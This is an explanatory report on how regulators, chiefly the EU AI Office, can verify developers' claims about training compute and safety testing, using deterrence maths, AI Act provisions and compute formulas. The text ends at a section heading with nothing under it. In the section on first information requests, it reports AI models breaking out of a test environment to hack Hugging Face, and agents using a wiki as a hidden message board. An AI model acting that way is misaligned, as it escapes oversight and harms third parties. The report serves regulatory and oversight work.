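# Checking AI developers' training claims when the verifier is a domestic regulator

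## What a regulator must be able to check, and how reliably

A training claim is a statement that an AI developer makes to a government about how it trained a model, including how much computing power and what data it used, and which safety steps its staff took. Lawmakers have begun to base legal duties on these claims. The European Union's strictest rules for general-purpose models start at around 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications used to measure training compute). California's 2025 law on frontier models starts at 10^26. In both places, the developer supplies the compute figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares European, American and British rules and finds that none of the three jurisdictions has an independent technical means of checking that a reported figure is right or that a developer has disclosed every relevant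 training run.

Research on closing that gap is called verification research. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as the ability of developers or third parties to verify claims about an AI system's development, behaviour, capabilities and safety. Much of this research is about verifying treaties. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) looked for methods that would work even against states determined to conceal a breach. A United Nations (2025) brief on frontier AI lists four ways to verify claims: human audits, software that produces records that are hard to falsify, hardware that attests to what developers did with it, and protection for whistleblowers.

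A domestic regulator starts from a better position than a treaty verifier. It may have privileged access, meaning a legal power to see records, code, model weights or sites that the public cannot see, under a duty of confidentiality. It can also fine a company that answers falsely. How much more proof it needs is a narrower question than it is under a treaty, and the answer can partly be calculated.

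Suppose a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion a year makes two claims to the regulator about a new model. The first is that training took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which keeps the model just under the European threshold. The second is that, before release, its staff tested whether the model could help with biological weapons, as the company's own safety framework requires. Either claim could be false, and the company would save time or money if the regulator believed it.

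### What a proof gives to strangers

In cryptographic terms, the developer is the prover and the regulator is the verifier. In the textbook setting, the verifier cannot enter the prover's premises or punish it, and the prover does not trust the verifier with its secrets.

A method of proof is sound if a false claim passes only with a small, stated probability. A typical target is 2^-40, about one in a trillion. The target is so low because a prover who is a stranger to the verifier often faces no penalty for a failed attempt and can try again, millions of times if a computer makes the attempts.

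A zero-knowledge proof shows the verifier that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. A developer could use one to show that its training run stayed under 10^25 FLOP without revealing the architecture, data or code. Researchers summarizing their own early scheme for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute described it as a way to emulate full access to a model and its dataset while keeping both hidden. They had got as far as logistic regression, a very simple kind of model.

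A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint of some data, deposited early. Anyone who later receives the data can recompute the fingerprint and compare the two, and changing even one character of the data gives a different result. The developer in the example could deposit a fingerprint of its test log on the day of the test and hand over the log itself only if asked. A matching fingerprint does not show that the content is true. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) points out that a developer who produces all the commitments alone can fabricate a consistent set for a computation that never took place. The paper's design therefore adds an outside device that observes the traffic between the machines.

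Attestation is the broadest of the four terms. It means evidence that is tied to a training claim and that another party can check, such as a signed log or a proof. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes one kind, "receipts" for work on AI chips. If a test report doesn't identify a particular set of weights, a regulator can't tell from it which model was tested.

Zero knowledge is much less useful when the verifier is a regulator rather than a stranger, because a duty of confidentiality already provides most of the same protection. California's law (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) limits access to developers' reports on internal use to officials with a specific need to know, and exempts those reports from public-records requests. Developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish but must keep the full version for five years. This protection is imperfect.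 *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies, and every extra copy of weights or code is another target. A developer may therefore reasonably prefer that inspectors come to its premises, which calls for secure rooms and vetted staff before cryptography.

For a domestic regulator, attestation can be a signed record with a named person answerable for it and, if available, a matching record at another company. Punishment can substitute for much of soundness, as the calculations on the next pages show. Legal powers are the weakest substitute for commitment. If a regulator demands a test log in September, the developer will produce one, but that won't establish that the log existed in March, before the release, rather than being written in response to the demand. A fingerprint of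 the log deposited in March would establish this at almost no cost.

### When lying does not pay

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated offending as an ordinary economic choice. People commit an offence if the utility they expect from it exceeds what they could get by using their time and resources in another way. Becker wrote that expected utility as

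EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, f the punishment in money terms, p the probability of conviction, and U the function that turns money into utility. For a company that cares only about expected money this becomes very simple. A lie brings a gain g and, with probability p, a fine f. Honesty brings neither. Lying does not pay when

p × f > g, or, put differently, p > g / f.

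In the deterrence condition, detection and punishment are substitutes. If the chance of detection is halved and the penalty is doubled, a risk-neutral company is deterred as well as before. Becker observed that catching offenders costs money while a fine only transfers it, so the cheapest policy against risk-neutral offenders is a low chance of conviction with a very high fine. This is the theoretical reason to think that a regulator can make do with much less than a cryptographic proof.

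Economists more often base the fine on the harm an offence does than on the offender's gain. Their rule, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789, divides the harm by the chance of detection. FindLaw, a legal reference site, gives the example of a $1,000 harm with a 25% detection rate, which requires a $4,000 fine. This rule permits an offence when the offender gains more than everybody else loses. Few people would want that for false statements to a regulator, so the expected fine for those should exceed the gain.

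Suppose a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion would gain €50 million by lying about its compute, because it would avoid tests and months of delay. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for misleading information, or €600 million in this case. At that fine, the chance of detection must exceed 50/600, or about 8.3%, to deter the lie, so a check that misses it nine times in ten is good enough. A check meeting the cryptographic standard of 2^-40 would miss it about once in a trillion attempts. For comparison with ordinary enforcement, *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) gives an arrest rate of 13.8% for burglary in the United States and an audit rate of 1.7% for individual tax returns in 1995.

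Under California law, by contrast, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). A developer that gained $50 million from a lie would still be $49 million ahead, even if the regulator caught every lie. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum of $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, but the developer would still have been $40 million ahead.

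Both results assume that the liar keeps the gain after detection. If the authority can also take the gain away, for example by making the company do the skipped work and hold the model back until it is done, then a company that is caught loses f + g, and the break-even rate falls to g / (f + g), which is 7.7% in the European case and 98% in the Californian one. Changing other assumptions affects the rate much more. In the table, which is again only illustrative, the liar keeps the gain.

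| Situation | Gain from the lie | Fine | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU maximum, turnover of €20 billion | €50 million | €600 million | above 8.3% |
| Same company, a tenth of the maximum | €50 million | €60 million | above 83% |
| EU maximum, turnover of €1 billion | €50 million | €30 million | no rate suffices |
| One violation in California | $50 million | $1 million | no rate suffices |
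| EU maximum, turnover of €20 billion, a lead over rivals at stake | €2 billion | €600 million | no rate suffices |

### Where the condition fails

A fine at a tenth of the maximum is plausible. The European Commission must weigh the gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase it. Sanctions elsewhere appear to have been low. Polinsky and Shavell cite an estimate that monetary sanctions on American corporations averaged 33% of the harm, though that estimate leaves out restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits.

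Late detection also weakens the threat. If the regulator finds the lie after five years, and the company discounts future money at 15% a year, a fine of €600 million is worth about €300 million on the day of the lie, and the required detection rate doubles to almost 17%. Fast growth has the opposite effect, because the European cap on fines rises with turnover. But a company that has failed by then pays little or nothing, and no fine can recall a model that has already spread. Polinsky and Shavell stress that deterrence depends on the perceived probability of detection, which a new regulator with no past cases can do little to control.

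A company's employees may not share its interest in avoiding penalties. The European and Californian penalties both fall on the developer, while the manager who signs off the biological-weapons test may be thinking of a bonus or a launch date. In theory, it need not matter who is penalized, because a firm and its employees can shift penalties between them by contract. But Polinsky and Shavell point out that an employee can lose only a salary and some savings, so a firm may be unable to stop misconduct such as bid-rigging, even by threatening dismissal. They conclude that personal criminal liability may then be worthwhile, even where the firm could pay the whole fine.

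Deterrence is hardest when developers are racing each other. A developer that expects half a year's lead to decide who dominates a market may value that lead in the billions, more than any fine capped at 3% of turnover. Baker and colleagues note that competition pushes even well-meaning companies to give national-security risks a lower priority. One response is to require evidence before the developer can realise the gain. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a regulator modelled on American aircraft certification, which would have to authorise both the training and the deployment of the largest models. The first difficulty it lists is that companies may deploy without approval, for instance internally. Another response is to raise detection towards the level that rival states would require of each other, which makes the regulator's task more like verifying a treaty. Brundage and colleagues call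 this level "treaty-grade" assurance. They consider it infeasible today but think domestic regulation could plausibly come to need it.

### Accusations that must hold up in court

The p in the deterrence condition is the overall chance that a lie leads to a fine. Polinsky and Shavell separate the chance of detection from the chance that a prosecution ends in a fine. If the regulator wins half its cases, it must detect the €50 million lie 16.7% of the time rather than 8.3%.

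A regulator may be unable to prove what it has found. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that when a developer spreads one training run over many small sites, a regulator that has identified one site may still be unable to prove that it is part of the run. In the EU and California, a wrong number is also not an offence by itself. The EU can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent infringement, and must first give the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. California exempts a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances.

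An honest developer can easily appear to have made a false claim. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a run of 10^25 FLOP on paper may take 1.5 × 10^25 on the hardware. At the same ratio, the 9 × 10^24 in the example becomes 1.35 × 10^25, well over the threshold.

False alarms of this kind are hard on the innocent, and they also weaken deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell write εA for the chance that an investigation clears a guilty party and εC for the chance that it convicts an innocent one. If p is now the chance of an investigation, a liar expects to pay p(1 − εA)f and an honest company pεCf. Only the difference between the two gives a reason to be honest, so lying pays whenever

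g > (1 − εA − εC) × p × f.

With a false acquittal rate (εA) of 20% and a false conviction rate (εC) of 10%, the regulator in the European example has to investigate 11.9% of statements instead of 8.3%. An extra percentage point in either error rate raises this share by the same amount.

When most developers tell the truth, a larger share of a check's flags are false alarms. Suppose that five statements in a hundred are false, and that a check flags 80% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. It will flag four false statements and nine or ten true ones, so about 70% of its flags will be wrong. A government monitoring a rival state can still use such a check, because it can ask questions, press for an inspection or quietly prepare to leave the agreement without having to justify itself to a court. A regulator that imposed fines on the same evidence would lose in court, and each lost case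 would make other developers think they were less likely to be penalized.

The noisy check is still useful for deciding whom to question. To decide the case, the regulator needs firmer evidence, such as internal documents, a witness or a second measurement with different sources of error. It can use its legal powers to get this evidence, which a verifier with no authority over the developer cannot do. Under Article 101, failure to supply a requested document is itself a ground for a fine, so a developer cannot escape a penalty simply by not responding.

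### The false claims open to a developer

A developer that means to lie will choose the lie most likely to succeed, so a strong check on one statement achieves little if another false statement would serve as well. Baker and colleagues divide the task into verifying that the declared uses of compute are what the developer says they are and verifying that there are no undeclared uses. The second part concerns coverage, which is whether the records include every relevant run and stage. Even a sound proof about one declared run cannot establish coverage. In the example, the developer has five options.

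- Understated compute: the run took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer reports 9 × 10^24. It may have shaved the total, or left out later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which California's definition expressly counts.
- Undeclared runs: the figure is correct for the run in the declaration, but the company also trained a larger model, perhaps for use by its own staff, and said nothing. The first two of the four levels of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe would not detect this.
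- Skipped safety stages: nobody ran the biological-weapons test, or staff ran a shortened version, and the developer says that it followed its framework.
- Backdated records: staff ran the test only after the release, or wrote the log after the regulator asked for it, and put an earlier date on it.
- Model substitution: the test took place and the results are real, but they belong to a different model from the one that customers use, for instance a version with stronger safeguards. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors build statistical signatures of the model they examined and compare them with the model in deployment.

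## The European Union's AI Office and its access to developers

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the office could only ask developers for information. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, examine models, order changes and impose fines. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI, but describes the office as significantly under-resourced.

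### From notification to fine

Under Article 52, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, the developer must first notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition for "systemic risk", or of learning that it will. The Act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10^25 FLOP. The notification must include information showing that the model meets the condition, and the developer may argue that the model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk.

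A company that puts its training run at 9 × 10^24 FLOP sends no notification, so the Commission has no figure to check. The Commission can still designate a model without a notification, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters and the number of business users as well as compute. The Commission could therefore bring this company's model under the stricter rules without first proving that the compute figure was false.

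Article 53 requires developers to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, including the model's architecture and number of parameters, the origin and amount of the training data, the training time, and the computing resources used, for example in FLOP. Developers of models with systemic risk must also describe their evaluations and the results. This is much of what a regulator needs to cross-check a compute figure, but the AI Office sees it only if it asks. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence need not write this documentation unless the model has systemic risk. A developer who understated an open model's compute would thus avoid both the documentation requirement and the stricter rules for models with systemic risk.

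Article 91 lets the Commission request this documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. This power is broad enough to cover job logs, chip inventories and the raw output of a safety test. In its request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A lawyer may reply for the company, but the company stays fully responsible for the reply's contents.

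Article 92 also lets the office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states. The office may do this if the developer's answers under Article 91 are insufficient, or to investigate the risks of a model with systemic risk. If the developer says its model is below the threshold, the office can use only the first of these grounds until the Commission designates the model as having systemic risk. The Commission may request access through an API (an interface through which other software sends queries to the model) or by other technical means, including source code.

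Article 78 binds everyone who applies the Act to confidentiality and expressly covers trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only information that is strictly necessary, must protect it against intruders and must delete it when they no longer need it. An authority that has deleted a training log can't compare it with a version that turns up later, although it could keep a cryptographic fingerprint of the log. Under Article 75, a national authority that can't complete its investigation of a high-risk system can ask the AI Office for relevant information about the underlying model, which the office must supply within 30 days. The national authority has the same duty of confidentiality, but sharing the information creates another copy to protect.

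The Commission's last step is a fine, which Article 101 caps at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same cap applies to breaches of the rules, unanswered requests, misleading answers and refusals of access. Article 101 sets no lower cap for failures under Articles 91 and 92. Christoph gives one of 1% or €7.5 million, but that figure appears in Article 99, which covers false information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify products. A drawback of the single cap is that a developer which skipped a required test, and then receives a request for the results, faces the same maximum fine whether it admits the breach, refuses to answer or invents the results. The Commission can punish lying more heavily only through the amount it chooses below the cap.

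### As much access as an employee

The Commission adopted the detailed rules on 20 July 2026 in Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755. The Commission's evaluators may request source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while they are using it. Their access can extend to every level the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can specify a minimum speed and capacity for the connection, and the developer may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluators' work.

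The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, as far as this is needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A developer that could read the evaluators' queries would learn which risks they suspected and might prepare its explanations accordingly. But without these logs, the developer will have no record of its own to consult if weights leak or if the two sides later disagree about what the evaluators did.

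This access is much more useful for detecting some of the five false claims than others. Evaluators with the weights and the hosting infrastructure can detect model substitution by comparing the model that customers use with the one in the test report. The weights also show the number of parameters, one of the inputs to a compute estimate, but not how long the chips ran or whether anybody carried out the biological-weapons test before the release. For that the Commission needs logs and internal messages, which it must request under Article 91. The regulation mentions the infrastructure that hosts a model but not the machines that trained it.

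The Commission may have outside experts do the work. In judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with that developer or another one during at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and follow security protocols. The developer can object to an expert in writing but cannot veto the choice.

If the case moves towards a fine, the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It may see the file only at that stage. The developer itself receives the documents that the findings mention, with other parties' secrets blacked out. The full documents go to a limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may not show them to anyone who hasn't signed the terms. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even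 from them. These limits would matter if, for example, a rival or a supplier had handed over records that contradicted the developer's figure.

Documents in these proceedings must carry a qualified electronic signature, which EU law treats like a handwritten one. The signature ties a log to a signatory and fixes its content, but only from the day of signing. A more promising provision allows for developers to share information with the Commission in real time, or nearly so, by methods that the Commission defines. Training logs received during the run would serve much the same purpose as a commitment.

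The Commission has five years from the offence to impose a fine. Each request for information, among other steps, restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court. At the 15% discount rate used earlier, a fine of €600 million imposed after ten years is worth about €148 million on the day of the lie, and the detection rate needed to deter a €50 million gain rises to about 34%.

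The Commission can act faster by ordering interim measures before it opens proceedings. It can do this in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects, and it needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement. The measures include keeping a model off the market. This is a more serious threat than a fine to a developer with a €2 billion lead at stake, because no fine under the Act could deter such a developer.

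### The first requests for information

The office started to use its new powers within weeks, after several incidents over the summer. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post (Gao Ya [高雅], 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

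The first letters went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described their contents in an interview for Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright because they had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Neither account mentions a question about training compute.

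The Commission hasn't named the recipients. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them. This is doubtful, since Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety request left out some developers already in close dialogue with the Commission. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) also relays a report that the requests went mainly to companies outside that informal exchange, and notes that the Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one.

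The companies with the largest training runs may therefore have been answering informally. In explaining its enforcement powers, the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and formal powers the fallback. This is a disadvantage when checking training claims, because a misleading answer given informally may not be punishable. Article 101 makes it punishable to ignore a request under Article 91 "or" to supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but it is unclear whether the second part covers statements made in informal conversations. A formal request removes that doubt, so the Commission would gain something by asking for a developer's compute figure under Article 91 even if it already has the figure.

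On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that had used a wiki in Graz as a message board. It would not say when the report had arrived, although the Act requires such reports without undue delay. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models.

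The first test of enforcement came in October, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, summarized the Euronews report as an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic by the AI Office, and added that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents. In late November, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, still described the Commission as questioning the two companies. The implementing regulation allows the Commission to use all its investigative powers before it formally opens proceedings, so such questioning may go on for some time without a formal case.

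### What a "simple request" obliges a developer to do

Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, reports that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". Recipients may be free to ignore the letters, as the title suggests, but that depends on the article under which the Commission sent them.

Under Article 91, the developer "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for not doing so. Article 91 has no category of simple requests. The term comes from Article 75a, which was added by an amending law, the AI Omnibus, that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case give the date), only four weeks before the letters. Article 75a covers AI systems, such as chatbots, rather than the models inside them. It lets the AI Office ask questions either by simple request or by formal decision. In a simple request, the office must tell the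 recipient that answering is voluntary but that any answer must be correct and not misleading. The ceiling on fines for a false answer is the lower one in Article 99. An incomplete answer is punishable only if the office asked by decision.

The August letters asked model developers about their duties as model developers, which suggests they were requests under Article 91. A recipient could check this in its own letter, since every request must state its legal basis. If Article 91 applied, the developers had to answer fully and correctly, whatever the letters were titled. They probably had a second chance, though. Euractiv describes a procedure in which the Commission sends a new request if the first goes unanswered, and fines the company only if it ignores both. Article 91 does not require the second request.

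Deterrence depends heavily on which article applies. Under Article 99, the developer with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of only €200 million for a false answer, so deterring a lie worth €50 million requires a 25% chance of detection instead of 8.3%.

### Inspections, borders and unreleased models

Articles 91 and 92 give the Commission no power to enter a building, and the implementing regulation adds none. The Commission must issue a written decision with a deadline before it gets access to infrastructure, so it cannot send evaluators to a data centre unannounced to check a claim about how a company trained a model.

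Article 75a allows the AI Office to carry out on-site inspections for AI systems that a company has built on its own model, and for those that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. Officials may enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared these powers to those in competition law. The powers are based on a 2019 regulation on market surveillance that permits unannounced inspections, although the AI Office must first inform the national authority and may need a judge's authorisation.

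| | Models (Articles 91, 92 and 101) | AI systems (Article 75a) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical subject | How a company trained and tested a model | A chatbot built on the company's own model |
| Duty to answer | Always | Only if the office asks by decision |
| Entry to premises | No | Yes, within the EU |
| Order to preserve documents | None in these articles | Yes |
| Maximum fine for a misleading answer | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million |

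Officials inspecting a chatbot could find and copy evidence about training, such as a message in which an engineer admitted that the compute figure was too low. Article 75a restricts the use of such material to the purposes of the AI Act, which include the rules on models, so the Commission could arguably rely on it. But the inspection would have to be about the chatbot, and a developer would surely challenge one that was a pretext for searching its training records.

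Much of the training happens outside the EU. The Act covers anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is established, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. A Californian developer must therefore send the logs of a data centre in Texas if the Commission asks for them, or open a remote connection to weights stored there. The Commission has difficulty finding out whether the logs are complete, because its officials can't enter the Texan site and Article 91 lets them request records only from the developer, not from the cloud company that ran the chips. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses a request, or exclude its model from the European market, but it may never have reason to do either if the developer sends logs that are plausible but incomplete.

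Models that a company keeps to itself are even harder to reach. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu's article argues that this is a structural gap, because the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face was in internal testing at the time. But Article 52 requires notification once a company knows that a model will meet the condition, which can be well before release. The Commission's guidance in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also treats a model as placed on the market if the developer builds it into its own system and makes that system available or puts it into service, and the exception for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk. A model that only researchers in San Francisco have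 used, and that has never been part of a service in Europe, still seems to fall outside the Act, so failing to declare its training run may not be a breach.

### What 36 people can do with the access

The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan. More than 30 companies received the copyright questions alone, so the unit had about one person per company. In May 2026 Christoph cited a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph also warned that the AI Omnibus, then a proposal, would add the supervision of many AI systems to the office's work. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission faced criticism at home over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

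The unit can draw on outside help, such as the scientific panel, ENISA and hired experts. But Christoph says independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models are even scarcer than the office's own staff. The rule on contracts in the previous 12 months is likely to reduce the number available further, because the people who know these models best have often worked for a developer recently.

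A unit of 36 could not follow every training run as it happens or read all of every developer's logs, but it does not need to do so to deter lies. Suppose that a thorough examination would expose a false compute claim eight times in ten. The office would then have to examine roughly one claim in ten, chosen unpredictably, to reach the 8.3% chance of detection that deters the developer in the example at the maximum fine. If developers released forty models in a year, that would mean four or five examinations, which seems feasible for a unit of this size. If the developer expected only a tenth of the maximum fine, deterrence would require an 83% chance of detection, which the office could not reach even by examining every claim.

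No one has been fined under the AI Act, so developers have no past fines to tell them what to expect. Christoph considers the EU's Digital Services Act, which the Commission also enforces, the closest precedent. The Commission opened its first proceedings against large platforms under that act within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

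## Understated compute near the 10^25 threshold

A developer whose model took slightly more than 10^25 FLOP to train has a reason to report slightly less. Above that threshold, the AI Act requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against intruders. These duties apply to a model below the threshold only if the Commission designates it.

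The largest developers gain little from understating their compute, because their models exceed the threshold many times over and nobody would believe a figure below it. Companies just reaching the threshold have a stronger incentive. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the cost of 10^25 FLOP at roughly $7 million, and computing gets cheaper every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the threshold by the end of 2028. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million. If understating compute saved such a company €2 million in tests and staff, the chance of detection would have to exceed 13% for that fine to deter it.

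### Two formulas and a worked example

A training run has no meter that shows its total FLOP, so the developer has to calculate the figure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, which is the share of that peak the chips reached. Chips fall well short of their peak because they must wait for data from memory and for earlier calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual utilisation range for language models.

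The other method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments it processes. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more, for a total of about six. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, P is the number used.

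Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from July 2024, for both methods to be tried. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. With 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the second formula gives 3.79 × 10^25. This agreement proves little, since Meta very probably calculated its budget with the same formula.

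The hardware figures are a better test. Meta's model card, in Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, gives 30.84 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, or 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. That is 78 days on 16,384 chips. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second in the usual 16-bit number format. Lockwood's *Llama 3.1* lists actual speeds of 380 to 430 trillion, depending on how Meta arranged the chips, which is a utilisation of 38% to 43%. The first formula then gives 4.2 to 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 11% to 26% more than the second.

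Some of that difference arises because the second formula ignores the extra computation that long texts require. Erben and colleagues cite a more detailed calculation of 4.06 × 10^25 for the same model. The rest may come from chip time spent on restarts after failures, or on later stages of training that the 15.6 trillion tokens do not include.

Both results are far above the threshold, so for Llama the difference has no legal effect. But the hardware method depends heavily on utilisation, which outsiders can rarely see. The Commission assumes 50% in the two hardware examples in its guidelines. An official who knew only Meta's chip-hours and made the same assumption would get 5.5 × 10^25, 45% more than the second formula gives. Across the usual range of utilisation, the same chip-hours give results from 2.2 to 6.6 × 10^25. The result also depends on the number format, because chips run about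 twice as fast in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one. A developer that trained in 8 bits but entered the 16-bit peak speed would halve its result.

### Checking the figure against other evidence

Erben and colleagues' first method for checking what developers declare is to make the developer estimate its compute with both formulas and compare the results. The more estimates a regulator has, the harder it is to understate the total without contradicting one of them. If the two estimates differ "to an implausible degree", which Erben and colleagues put at more than tenfold, or conflict with other things the developer has disclosed, the regulator has evidence of a breach. It can then ask for the inputs to each formula. They consider this highly feasible because the AI Office could do it all with its existing powers to demand documents.

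A regulator can also estimate chip-hours from electricity use. The AI Act's documentation rules cover a model's known or estimated energy consumption. At 700 watts per chip, Llama's 30.84 million chip-hours come to 21.6 gigawatt-hours, so a developer that reported a third of those hours would have to explain why it had used so much power. The electricity figure has to come from a meter or a utility bill, because one calculated from the reported chip-hours would agree with them even if they were wrong. Meta evidently calculated the greenhouse gas emissions on its model card from chip-hours, since they come to about 0.41 tonnes per megawatt-hour of chip power for all three Llama models listed.

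Measurements at the chips could reveal more than the hours of chip use, because a chip draws more power when it is working hard than when it is waiting. In a small experiment on two older Nvidia chips, a researcher estimated the FLOP of 88 training workloads from power readings alone, with a median error of 12.9%. Using a small neural network and some further readings reduced the error to 10.4%. When the researcher deliberately changed the workloads to distort the estimates, the median error rose to about 25%, and the most effective change hid 41% of the FLOP. These results are encouraging, but they may not carry over from two chips in a workstation to thousands in a data centre, and a regulator would need access to the readings during the run.

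With the third method, a regulator could test the finished model and infer roughly how much compute went into it, without access to trade secrets. This works because larger training runs produce models that make fewer errors on unfamiliar text, and a model's error rate predicts its scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. Erben and colleagues suggest using this method for spot checks on models said to be clearly below the threshold.

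Test scores are too imprecise a measure of a model's training compute to settle cases near the threshold. Training methods keep improving, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, cites research that estimates the improvement is equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. A regulator that compared a new model with others from 18 months earlier could thus overestimate its compute fourfold and wrongly suspect an honest developer with an efficient method of lying. A developer could also hide its compute by training its model to do badly on the tests, although few companies would want to publish poor scores.

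Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware formula if a regulator has to choose between the two, because it is simple, covers any training method and reveals less about the model's design. Keeping the design confidential matters less when the regulator has privileged access and can demand the architecture and the number of tokens anyway. The AI Office therefore has little reason not to use both formulas and compare the results.

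In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some piece of hardware fails about every half hour, and logs for every chip would be unwieldy. One proposal is that regulators consider accepting averages instead, such as mean utilisation and total running time. This would save honest developers much work, but it is debatable because averages are also the easiest figures to falsify. A regulator could accept averages in the first report and still require the developer to keep the detailed logs.

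Erben and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness of comparing estimates, which is that it does not detect fraud. The developer supplies all the inputs and will pass if it falsifies them consistently. To verify compute directly, the authority or a third party it trusts would need access to the hardware. Honest estimates from the two formulas can differ by a factor of two, so a gap of that size does not prove misreporting.

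### A run of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP reported as 0.95 × 10^25

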